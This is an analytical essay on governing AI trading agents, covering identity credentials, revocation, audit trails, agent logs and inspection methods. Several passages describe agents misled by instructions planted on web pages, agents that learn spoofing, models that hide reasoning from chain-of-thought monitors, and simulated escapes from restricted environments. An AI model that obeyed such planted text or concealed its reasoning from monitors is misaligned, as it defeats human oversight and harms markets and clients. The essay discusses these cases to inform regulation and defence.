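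Investors who write their own programs need to register them only if they send more than ten orders a second to an exchange. Below that threshold, their orders carry a generic mark showing that they came from a program. Brokers must reject orders above the threshold unless they come from a registered algorithm, so the threshold also limits how fast unregistered programs can trade. An unregistered version of the faulty agent in the earlier loss estimate would lose $2,000 a second instead of $200,000.

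At ten orders a second, a program could place 225,000 orders in a trading session of six and a quarter hours without registering. In Shanghai, the same program would cross the daily threshold for high-frequency trading after about 33 minutes.

The generic mark also cannot be used to tell one small program from another. If 10,000 of them malfunctioned together, a kill switch applied to that mark would stop every unregistered program in the market, including those working properly. The broker can still separate them by account. Investors who connect their own programs must also use a static IP address (a fixed internet address), which they may change at most once a week.

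#### False marks

The National Stock Exchange of India (NSE) automatically rejects orders whose access code and algorithm identifier conflict. One digit of the 13-digit access code shows whether a program sent the order, and another field holds the algorithm's identifier. Since 4 August 2025, under its *Pre-Trade risk controls* (2025), NSE has rejected any order whose digit indicates a program but whose identifier is zero. It also rejects any order that has an algorithm's identifier but whose digit indicates manual trading.

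This catches contradictions, but a program whose orders carry the manual digit and no identifier would still pass. To make that harder, NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) bases the mark on how an order arrives. Every order sent through a client's API connection counts as algorithmic. Orders from a form on the broker's website or mobile app count as manual if the form accepts only manual entry.

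Language-model agents weaken the second assumption. Mohanty notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that agents can now browse, click and type almost as well as people. An agent that filled in the order form on a broker's website would probably send orders marked as manual. It would be much slower than an API connection, but many such agents could still sell together in response to the same headline.

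#### Extra duties for black boxes

India's framework is one of the few laws that regulate opacity itself. SEBI divides algorithms into white boxes, whose logic is disclosed and can be replicated, and black boxes, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, a regulated profession, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm as a new one and write a new report.

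The definition of a black box depends on what the user knows, so a ten-line program is one if its seller hides the code. A neural network is presumably one too, but even its provider can't state its logic. A report could describe the network's training data, objective and past results without explaining why it made a particular trade. The provider also keeps the report and only has to confirm to the exchange that it exists. These duties are useful for making a registered person answer for what the seller keeps secret, but they do much less to address learned behaviour.

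A provider that retrains a model every night would need about 250 new registrations and reports a year if each retraining counted as a change in logic. Otherwise, one identifier would cover 250 different models. A reasonable compromise would be to register the training method and the agent's limits, and to require a new registration when either changes.

#### Delays and current status

SEBI planned to apply the framework from 1 August 2025 but postponed it to October after brokers and vendors asked for more time. Most brokers were still not ready, so SEBI (2025) set a series of deadlines. Brokers that missed them were barred from signing up new API clients starting on 5 January 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

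In November 2026 the NSE warned brokers not to class ordinary investors as "tech-savvy", the category for people who write their own algorithms (Business Standard, *Street signs*, 2026). A vendor could use the label to pass off its product as its customers' own work and avoid registration. Brokers must get a signed undertaking from each tech-savvy client, and are fined ₹5,000 (a little over $50) for each one missing, up to ₹100,000. The fine is a weak deterrent because a broker that skipped the undertaking for 2,000 clients would pay no more than one that skipped it for 20.

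SEBI is also preparing separate guidelines on AI in capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

### Signed credentials for AI agents

India's system works because a broker stands between the agent and the exchange. An AI agent that deals with many online services needs portable proof of identity. One option is a signed credential, a small file that records whom the agent acts for and what it may do.

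The signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The owner signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose a furniture company wants an agent to buy timber:

1. **Issue.** A bank checks that the company exists and signs a credential containing the company's name and public key.
2. **Delegation.** The company signs a second credential, which allows its agent to buy timber for up to $5,000 an order until 6 p.m. The agent signs a third for a helper agent, with a limit of $1,000.
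3. **Verification.** The helper sends a marketplace an order for $800 of timber, signed with its own private key, along with all three credentials. The marketplace checks the signatures and expiry times, and that the order is within every limit in the chain.
4. **Revocation.** If the company wants to stop the agent, it tells the marketplace to refuse the second credential. The helper's credential depends on that one, so it stops working too.

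The chain prevents the helper from giving itself more authority than the agent had, but it does not limit total spending. If the agent creates ten helpers and each places five $800 orders, they spend $40,000 without breaking any limit. To cap the total, somebody would have to keep a running count of spending across all the helpers and marketplaces, much as a broker has to add up a client's positions on several exchanges.

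Checking a signature takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so the four checks in this example take less than half a millisecond. That delay is negligible for a language-model agent but far too long for a firm that trades in microseconds. Such a firm's agent would instead prove its identity when it logs in, and the venue would accept its orders for the rest of the session.

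### Revocation at machine speed

Accepting a stored, or cached, credential saves time but makes revocation slower. The credential remains usable until it expires or the venue learns that somebody has revoked it. For the faulty agent that loses $200,000 a second, the wait could cost this much:

| How revocation takes effect | Longest wait | Loss during the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The credential expires after an hour | 1 hour | $720 million |
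| The credential expires after five minutes | 5 minutes | $60 million |
| The venue downloads a list of revoked credentials every ten seconds | 10 seconds | $2 million |
| The issuer sends each revocation straight to the venue | 5 milliseconds | $1,000 |

In the first three cases, the average wait is half the maximum if revocations come at random moments. The agent would probably run out of money before it lost $720 million. All four figures leave out the time needed to notice the fault, which may be the longest delay.

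India requires API sessions to log out every day. That stops a forgotten program from running for months on one login, but someone who steals a login when the market opens could use it until the close unless the broker ends the session.

A venue could ask the issuer before every action whether the agent's credential is still valid. If the issuer is 300 kilometres away, each answer takes at least 2 milliseconds. That delay is fine for an agent that acts every few seconds, but an agent that waited for each answer could act at most 500 times a second. The venue would also depend on the issuer's servers, and if they failed, it would have to refuse every agent or risk accepting agents with revoked credentials.

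Very short credential lifetimes have a similar weakness. If credentials last one second and the issuer's servers fail, all the agents that rely on that issuer stop within about a second. If those agents include market makers, their bids would disappear together, as in the crash version of the loop-gain example.

Fast venues are safer if they keep a list of revoked credentials in memory on their own computers and let issuers add to it directly. That way, if an issuer's servers fail, only new revocations are late. The venue should also cancel a revoked agent's waiting orders, because the agent can no longer sign a cancellation itself.

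### Proposals and NIST's work

Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, should have an identifier. Other parties could use it to look up information such as the system's safety certificates or whom to contact to shut it down. The researchers thought identifiers were most justified for systems that could have large effects, for instance by making financial transactions or contacting people.

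This is finer-grained than the EU or Indian system and suits AI agents well, since two instances of one model may have different instructions and owners. It would also produce an enormous number of identifiers, most of them useful only if they could be traced to a principal who could be held responsible for the instance.

There are still no common standards for agent identity. Reid and colleagues list them among the missing elements that other controls depend on, and Mohanty recommends that government AI safety institutes lead an open process to write standards for identifying agents and attributing their actions.

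The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose technical guidance many companies follow voluntarily, has started on part of this work. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), proposes a demonstration of how companies could identify agents and control what they may do. The project is intended to produce a practical guide based on commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

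The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a conference talk on NIST's next steps in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). One came from SpruceID, a company that builds open-source identity software. Its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) told NIST that existing identity systems can be adapted for agents. This is plausible, but the company would benefit if NIST agreed.

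NIST's project is a step towards guidance and creates no legal duty. It starts with agents inside one company, which is the easier case because a single department can name every agent and revoke its access. When agents from different companies interact, somebody has to decide whose signatures to accept and who must act on a revocation.

### Privacy and exclusion

If a person's agent uses the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a law firm could combine their records of what it did. Traders similarly worry that rivals who could see which algorithm sent each order might work out the algorithm's strategy. The EU's system largely avoids the second problem by keeping the algorithm designations in records for regulators.

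For personal agents, the issuer could provide a different pseudonym for each website and reveal the owner only under a court order. But websites could then no longer apply a joint limit to one person's agents, since they couldn't tell which pseudonyms belonged to the same person. The issuer could do the counting for them, but it would then hold a detailed record of the person's activity. Pseudonyms seem better for ordinary shopping, while a shared identifier is easier to justify in markets, where a hidden position can harm others.

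Registration also costs money, which is harder for small developers to afford. KSandK's *SEBI’s New Regulatory Framework for Retail Algorithmic Trading* notes that India's rules raise compliance costs for brokers and financial technology companies. Under NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), an analyst who wants to offer a black-box algorithm must also become an approved algorithm provider and can't use another provider's platform instead.

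Clear rules can also lower costs. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, cut the price of its market-data API from ₹2,000 to ₹500 a month after the NSE published its standards. TradingQnA's *A Comprehensive Overview of NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Framework* quotes a post in which Zerodha's chief executive attributed the cut to reduced regulatory risk. One broker's price cut doesn't show that costs fell overall, and it doesn't help a small provider that must register as a research analyst.

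Developers of open-source software often don't know who runs it, so it makes more sense to place identity requirements on whoever connects an agent to a venue. India largely does this, but it lets investors share a self-built registered algorithm only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Anyone else who downloaded the code would presumably have to register it again.

### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

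A thief who obtains an agent's private key can sign orders in its name. Tying the key to a static IP address prevents it from working on the thief's own computer. Narrow limits and early expiry reduce the loss if the thief gets past that check.

None of this stops an attacker who misleads the agent instead of stealing its key, for example by planting false instructions on a web page it reads. The agent then signs a harmful order with a valid credential. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the US broker Robinhood had more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. If an attacker misled 1,500 agents, 1% of that number, and each sold $5,000 of the same small company's shares, the orders would total $7.5 million, all with valid credentials. Credentials would help the broker find the affected accounts, but a limit on what each agent may trade would do more to prevent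 the damage.

### Identity without good behaviour

An identifier shows who is acting but not how the agent will behave. In the crash version of the loop-gain example, the gain would still have been 1.2 if all hundred funds' orders had carried the correct names. Knight was also a known and properly registered firm when it sent its orders.

Requiring agents to have names makes other controls more precise. A rate limit can cover a whole firm, and a kill switch can stop one faulty version. Names also let venues build a history for each agent, which is useful when nobody can inspect its reasoning. For example, a thousand cancelled orders are much better evidence of spoofing when they are all under one name than when each is under a different one.

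Banning an agent's name only works if new names are hard to get. Suppose an agent can make $50,000 by misleading other traders, and the venue catches it half the time and bans its name. If a new name costs $100, the owner will buy another. If the owner instead forfeits a deposit when the agent is caught, the deposit has to exceed $100,000 to make the scheme unprofitable. Few small developers could afford that, so a venue would do better to set the deposit according to how much an agent may trade.

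## Records and reconstruction after the event

Registered names also make old records more useful. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of actions that investigators can use to reconstruct an event. The trail can't stop a failure that lasts milliseconds, but without it, regulators may never learn which of their other controls failed.

### What the record has to contain

Reconstructing a market event requires records of cancelled orders as well as trades. Suppose a market maker bids $10.00 for 1,000 shares, and the next best bid is $9.90. The market maker cancels, and a millisecond later a fund sells 100 shares at $9.90. A record of trades alone shows a tiny sale moving the price by 1%, which makes the fund look reckless, although the cancellation explains the fall. Henrichs and colleagues lacked records of cancellations for the ultrafast crashes they studied.

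The trail also needs to include rejected orders and failed cancellations. Aquilina and colleagues could count the races on the London exchange only because they had the messages from traders who lost. If a pre-action check blocks an agent's attempts to trade with itself, the rejections may be the only evidence of those attempts.

Orders pass through several firms before they trade. The US rule therefore covers each order from its inception through routing, cancellation, modification or execution, according to the Federal Register (2026). Each step needs an identifier that links it to the previous step. Without these links, investigators can't tell which small orders came from which large one.

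Investigators can easily sequence these entries within one exchange, because its software handles the orders for a share one at a time and can number them. They have to compare clocks to sequence entries from different exchanges.

### Clocks that disagree

Suppose Fund A sells a share on one exchange at 10:00:00.005. Fund B sees the lower price and sells on another exchange a millisecond later, at 10:00:00.006. If the clock on Fund A's exchange is 1 millisecond fast and the clock on Fund B's is 1 millisecond slow, the records will show Fund A's sale at 10:00:00.006 and Fund B's at 10:00:00.005. Anyone who merges them will conclude that Fund B started the selling.

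Two clocks showing different times could both have been legal under the EU's 2017 standard. According to the UK copy in the FCA's handbook, a trading venue's clock could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) by up to 1 millisecond if its system took more than 1 millisecond to handle a message. Venues that took 1 millisecond or less had to stay within 100 microseconds, as did firms using high-frequency techniques. Under *Level of accuracy for operators of trading venues*, handling time runs from when a message reaches the venue's outer gateway to when the gateway sends an acknowledgement.

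The EU's 2017 standard let firms take the time from satellites if they removed any offset from UTC, according to EUR-Lex. GPS time, for example, is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. The EU repealed the standard through a new regulation on clocks and market data, published in November 2025 and listed in Europalov's *Verdipapirmarkedsforordningen (MiFIR)* (2025).

If each clock can be wrong by up to *ε*, two timestamps prove which event came first only if they differ by more than 2*ε*. The table applies this test to the 2017 limits and to a rule the SEC proposed in November 2026, as described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

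| Clocks | Largest error of each | Gap needed to prove the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU 2017, fast venues and high-frequency firms | 100 microseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| EU 2017, slower venues | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| US proposal, most business clocks | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| US proposal, clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports | 1 second | 2 seconds |

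The ten rounds of selling in the loop-gain crash took 50 milliseconds in total, which is within the error the US proposal would allow for most clocks. An exchange's own numbering would still show the order in which sales reached it. The loose limit would mainly make it harder to tell what happened at and between brokers before the sales reached the exchange.

Investigators can sometimes correct the clocks afterwards. Suppose a broker sends an order at time *t*₁ on its own clock. The exchange's clock reads *t*₂ when the order arrives and *t*₃ when the acknowledgement leaves, and the broker's clock reads *t*₄ when it gets the reply. If both journeys take equally long, the exchange's clock is ahead by

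*((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄))/2*

If the four readings are 0, 2.5, 2.6 and 1.1 milliseconds, the exchange's clock is 2 milliseconds ahead. This calculation works only if both firms kept all four times, and requiring them to do so would impose little burden.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Flash Crash lasted 36 minutes, from the start of the large sell program until prices had nearly recovered. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Staff needed some of that time to interview firms and analyze what they had collected, but poor records also contributed to the delay. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining data from separate systems, which often lacked the shared fields needed to link one order's records, as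 cumbersome and error-prone.

The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. It had presumably been working on it before the crash, since it justified the trail by the speed and dispersion of markets in general. It adopted the rule, known as Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in 2016. The exchanges reported that the system was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

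The Consolidated Audit Trail was expected to receive about 14.6 trillion records a year. It received 154 trillion events in 2024, or roughly 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief". That is fair for the total, but the cost per record was lower than expected. The original estimate works out at about $3.80 per million records, and the 2025 budget at about $1.60 per million of the previous year's events. The total rose because agents sent far more messages than expected.

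The consolidated audit trail's 2026 budget is $156 million, after a series of cuts. Some of the savings make the trail less useful. Changes approved in March reduced the data it must keep and the processing it must do, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

In 2025, the operators of the Consolidated Audit Trail had until 9 p.m. on the next trading day to provide provisional links between the steps of each order, and until 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day to provide final ones, according to the SEC's *Reducing the Operating Costs of the Consolidated Audit Trail*. This is still much faster than the old process. But the trail covers shares and options, not futures, where the Flash Crash began, so investigators of a similar crash today would still have to merge two regulators' data.

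#### Personal data

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail required it to collect investors' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers. Critics objected that keeping this information in one database would expose millions of people to hackers and warrantless government surveillance. The American Securities Association, an industry group that has sued over the trail's funding, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

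The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the data they already held. Regulators now rely on older systems for this information, including one for sending requests to brokers.

Replacing investors' names with codes does little harm to reconstruction. Investigators can still work out the order of events, as long as each investor has the same code at every broker. Otherwise, a fund with 500 accounts would look like 500 unrelated sellers.

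#### The 2026 proposal

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, and Congress would fund the system. Randall puts the intended savings at more than $100 million a year. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the current system stays in place in the meantime.

Large parts of the industry support public funding, which would spare them the cost. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the main US securities trade group, blames the current structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. A single accountable owner would probably control costs better. The risk is that the audit trail would then depend on an annual political budget, and a year of missing records is impossible to recreate later.

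### What records can and cannot establish

A complete audit trail shows what agents did and in what order, but not why. Suppose Fund B sells shortly after Fund A. Fund B's agent may have reacted to Fund A's sale, or both agents may have read the same headline.

The distance between the two funds' servers can sometimes show that one agent wasn't reacting to the other. If the servers are 150 kilometres apart, news of Fund A's sale needs at least 0.5 milliseconds to reach Fund B. Suppose the two funds' trades are timestamped 0.2 milliseconds apart and both clocks are within 100 microseconds of UTC. The true gap is then at most 0.4 milliseconds, so Fund B's agent can't have been reacting to Fund A's sale. With a gap of 2 milliseconds, it could have been reacting either to the sale or to a signal that both agents received. Precise clocks could help to settle which of these happens in an ultrafast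 crash, which price data alone cannot do.

Records are useless if nobody reads them or if they are discarded too soon. Knight Capital's staff did not read the e-mails that warned of a problem. The fault dated from a code change seven years before the failure, so a firm that kept records for only five years would have lost the explanation. Histories of code changes take up little space compared with records of orders, so it makes sense to keep them much longer.

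### Logs for AI agents

An order record captures most of what a trading program did, because the program's only actions are orders. An AI agent may also read web pages, run code and send messages. Reid and colleagues describe such an agent as three parts: a language model, a harness that runs its loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools, memory and other services. A log that names only the model therefore leaves out the harness and the scaffold.

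Suppose an agent sells a client's shares because of a false news story. A good log would contain the story, the agent's instructions and the contents of its memory. It would show which versions of the model, harness and scaffold were running, which could show that the supplier had updated the model the night before. It would also include each tool call and the reply, including the sell order and the broker's confirmation, and any reasoning the model wrote down before it acted.

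The stated reasoning is the weakest of this evidence. A model can produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with what determined its action, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that unfaithful explanations can make people trust an agent too much. The reasoning is still worth keeping because text that describes a plan to mislead other traders gives the firm a good reason to investigate, though the absence of anything suspicious proves very little.

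Qi and colleagues also recommend tamper-evident logs. A firm can make them by putting a hash of each entry in the next one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The firm could still rewrite the entire chain, so somebody outside it should regularly receive the latest hash. These logs can contain customers' letters and medical details, which raises the same privacy problem as the CAT. Removing personal details may also remove the words that misled the agent.

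### Why a replay may differ

*The Blueprint Already Exists*, an essay by ssavitt, argues that records of AI agents' actions should be modelled on financial audit trails. Each record would include the time, a hash of the inputs, the instructions in force and the action taken. Investigators could then run the agent again on the stored inputs and check that it made the same decision. The essay calls this deterministic replay and treats it as what makes a log legally useful. The essay is also partly a pitch for software that would do this.

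Replay works well for most conventional programs if somebody has kept the code, inputs and timing, but it is unreliable for language models.

Models usually pick each word partly at random. If a replay has a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step, the chance that it matches the original run for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Turning off a model's random choice of words may not be enough to reproduce its output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer adds the fours one at a time, but 1,010 if it adds them to each other first. A supplier's computers process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of addition. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model picks,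 and so change the rest of the output.

By the time of a replay, a web page the agent read may also have changed, and the supplier may have retired the model. Storing every tool's reply preserves the page's original text, but only the supplier can preserve the model. In a market, other agents would have responded differently to a different order, so replaying one agent cannot show how the whole crash would have unfolded.

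ssavitt's argument therefore asks too much of replay. A log that stores the agent's actual output already proves what the agent did, whether or not anyone can reproduce it. Repeated replays are better used as an experiment. If the agent sells in 900 of 1,000 runs with the false story and in 50 without it, the story very probably influenced the sale. This is about as close as records can come to explaining an opaque agent's decision.

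### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Two US states have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow large developers 72 hours once it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

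| Event or deadline | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Ten rounds of selling in the loop-gain crash | 0.05 seconds |
| The Flash Crash | 36 minutes |
| Knight Capital's failure | 45 minutes |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours |
| California's usual reporting deadline | 15 days |
| Final findings on the Flash Crash | 147 days |

An agent that acts 1,000 times a second could take 259 million more actions before New York's 72-hour reporting deadline. The reports can still protect other users of the same model. If a fault caused one incident a day among those users, about three more would occur before New York's deadline and 15 before California's.

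Most failures of trading agents would fall outside these laws. California's list covers deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that materially increases such risks. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model evading control. New York's definition is similar. A crash in which a hundred agents sensibly cut their losses would probably not count, however large it was. The duty also falls on the model's developer, who may not know what a trading firm's agent did.

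### Whether audit only deters and teaches

Records do not reduce the loss while a fast failure is under way. Audit can still deter misconduct and help regulators set better limits, and it may have other uses.

Audits after the event are not especially good at deterring misconduct or at providing lessons for the future. A trader who plans to spoof may fear an investigation, but that threat cannot deter anyone from a strategy that an agent found by itself and nobody noticed. At most, it gives firms a reason to test and monitor their agents more carefully. The lessons from an audit can also arrive slowly, or apply less well to the next crash than to the last one.

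When harm consists of many small actions, an audit can work much like a slow kill switch. Suppose an agent has learned to spoof and takes $10,000 a day from other traders. Over 250 trading days, it would take $2.5 million. If the firm checked its records every week and recognized the pattern, it could stop the agent after $50,000. But the check has to be very accurate. A test that wrongly flagged one in a billion of the Consolidated Audit Trail's daily records would raise about 610 false alarms a day.

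Records also let people undo some of the damage. After the Flash Crash, exchanges could cancel trades made at extreme prices only because they knew who had traded with whom. Similarly, a company can reverse an agent's mistaken refunds if it has a list of them.

Reversing trades can hurt traders who bought during a crash. Suppose a trader buys a collapsing share and sells futures as protection. If the exchange later cancels the purchase, the trader is left with only the futures and loses money if prices rise. Traders who expect this may not bid in the next crash, when the market most needs buyers. Exchanges can reduce the problem by publishing in advance how far a price must move before they will cancel a trade.

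## Testing and inspecting agents that nobody fully understands

Records explain a failure only after it has happened. An examiner who finds the fault before the agent is deployed has days or weeks to deal with it, however fast the agent is. The examiner can read the agent's code, study its internal workings or what it writes about its own reasoning, or watch what it does in trials.

### Regulation AT

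In December 2015 the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required certain firms that traded by algorithm to register, and trading firms, brokers and exchanges each to run pre-action checks. The most disputed part concerned source code. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, firms would have had to keep repositories of the source code for their trading strategies and make them available to the CFTC. The agency would not have needed a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court.

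The industry objected strongly. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) describes 54 comment letters that opposed, among other things, the registration of trading firms, the three layers of checks and the access to code. Another 19 letters, all expressing concern, followed a public meeting in June 2016. Woodward's *The Need for Speed* (2017) reports that some trading firms covered up their servers at the exchange so that competitors could not learn anything from them. Firms that secretive would probably have worried about the government holding copies of their code.

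A revised version in November 2016 dropped one layer of checks. It also required the agency to use either a subpoena or a special call, a demand that the commissioners would have to approve, to get the code. Most of the 27 further letters were also critical, and the agency did not act on the proposal for more than three years. On 25 June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. They also ruled out any future proposal to make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the source code provision "likely unconstitutional".

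The CFTC replaced its proposed Regulation AT with three short principles for exchanges, adopted in final form in January 2021 (Justia, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission January 11, 2021*, 2021). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that Regulation AT would have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while the technology changed. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, thought the three principles required nothing that exchanges were not already doing. He argued that compulsory message limits could have prevented a surge in the autumn of 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures (contracts on interest rates) reportedly grew tenfold.

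Behnam also said that a few unpopular ideas were no reason to abandon the rest of the proposal, and he seems right. Price checks and message limits work without anyone reading source code, but the dispute over that code helped defeat them. The code would have been much less useful to the CFTC than either side seemed to assume.

### What the code leaves out

Code is useful evidence about programs that people design. It can show that a spoofing strategy was deliberate, or that a firm never connected a limit to anything. But even complete and accurate code can leave out the source of danger. The sell program in the Flash Crash followed a rule that was easy to understand, but the danger came from the fast firms' reselling, which was not in the program's code.

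The code in a repository may also differ from the code that is running. Knight Capital's repository presumably contained the new version of its router, but the eighth server was still running the old one.

An inspector learns even less from the code of a learned system. The code takes the latest prices, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, repeats this many times and sends an order. The same code might be a cautious market maker with one set of weights and a spoofer with another. Having the weights does not help much either. An inspector who read one number a second would need nearly 12 days to get through a small network with a million weights, and more than 31,000 years for a model with a trillion. She would still not know what the agent does, because no single weight has a meaning of its own. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts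 to do better, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

An inspector can learn more from the code that trains the agent. A single line may reward the agent for a whole desk's profit, which can give it an incentive to manipulate a benchmark. The line doesn't show whether the agent learned to do so, but the inspector can use it to decide what to test for.

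A firm's description of its agent is a poor substitute for the software. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated seven published trading agents twice, once from the papers and once from the released code. The ratings matched on only 39 of 63 points, and four of the seven releases lacked a component that the paper or documentation described. A regulated bank's documents are probably better than those of these academic projects, but checking them against the code takes little effort.

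### Looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. They also look for circuits, which are connected parts of the network that together perform a task.

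The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run the model on thousands of examples labelled, for instance, as honest or deceptive, and record its internal activity. They fit a simple formula that separates the two groups. When the model is in use, the formula produces a score at every step. If the formula uses 10,000 internal values, it needs about 10,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a few microseconds. A probe is therefore one of the few kinds of inspection that could be fast enough for an agent that acts in milliseconds.

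Accuracy is the harder part. A probe that raised a false alarm only once in 100,000 steps would be very good, but on an agent that acts 1,000 times a second, it would still raise one every 100 seconds. A probe also shows only that the model contains some information, not that the model acts on it. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, report that developers are starting to deploy simple probes, but more advanced methods are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

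Explanations built from circuits are more ambitious, and they seem a natural thing to file with a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same explanation. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, on a task that researchers know well. The model has to supply "Mary" at the end of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

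Analysts have to make several choices before they can look for a circuit, such as how to disable part of the network and how to measure the effect. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options, all taken from published software, and 7,561 of them produced an explanation. He then automatically translated each explanation into the kind of statement a supplier might file. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) located the behaviour in the early layers of the network, and the second most common (28%) located it in the late layers. Fixing the most influential choice, the measure of success, reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

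The circuits had some value, because when Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the real ones disagreed less often than random ones (27% against 42%). But a regulator could not rely on a filing that another careful analyst would contradict more than half the time. The study covers only one small model and one task. Analysts might agree more about larger models, although there is no obvious reason why they would.

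*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, describes full mechanistic understanding of agents on long tasks as far beyond current capabilities. It describes narrower targets as more promising, such as finding the circuits that make a model follow harmful instructions. For now, interpretability can give an investigator a lead or a firm an extra warning of problems, but it cannot support a certificate that an agent is safe.

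### Reading the stated reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is much easier to read than a circuit. Firms commonly have a second model review the text and the actions and block anything suspicious. This helps only if the first model needs to write down the reasoning that matters.

That condition is getting weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes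 or so.

Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

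OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training improves a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while later stages of training can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of what a monitor could catch, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI has little reason to publish that about its own products unless it believes it.

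AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or complicated actions. In its simulated escapes from a restricted environment, monitors caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complex steps. Such monitoring hardly applies to fast agents, because a trading network that responds in microseconds writes no reasoning, and a language model that takes several seconds to review an order would be too late to stop it.

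### Conformance and stress tests

Testing doesn't require an explanation of how an agent works, because the examiner only has to observe what it does. EU rules for trading firms rely heavily on testing. The 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires a firm to test an algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in a stressed market.

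A conformance test checks only whether the firm's system and the venue's work together, for instance whether the firm's software correctly handles a rejected order or a cancelled trade. It doesn't evaluate the trading strategy, so a firm with a terrible strategy could still get a perfect result.

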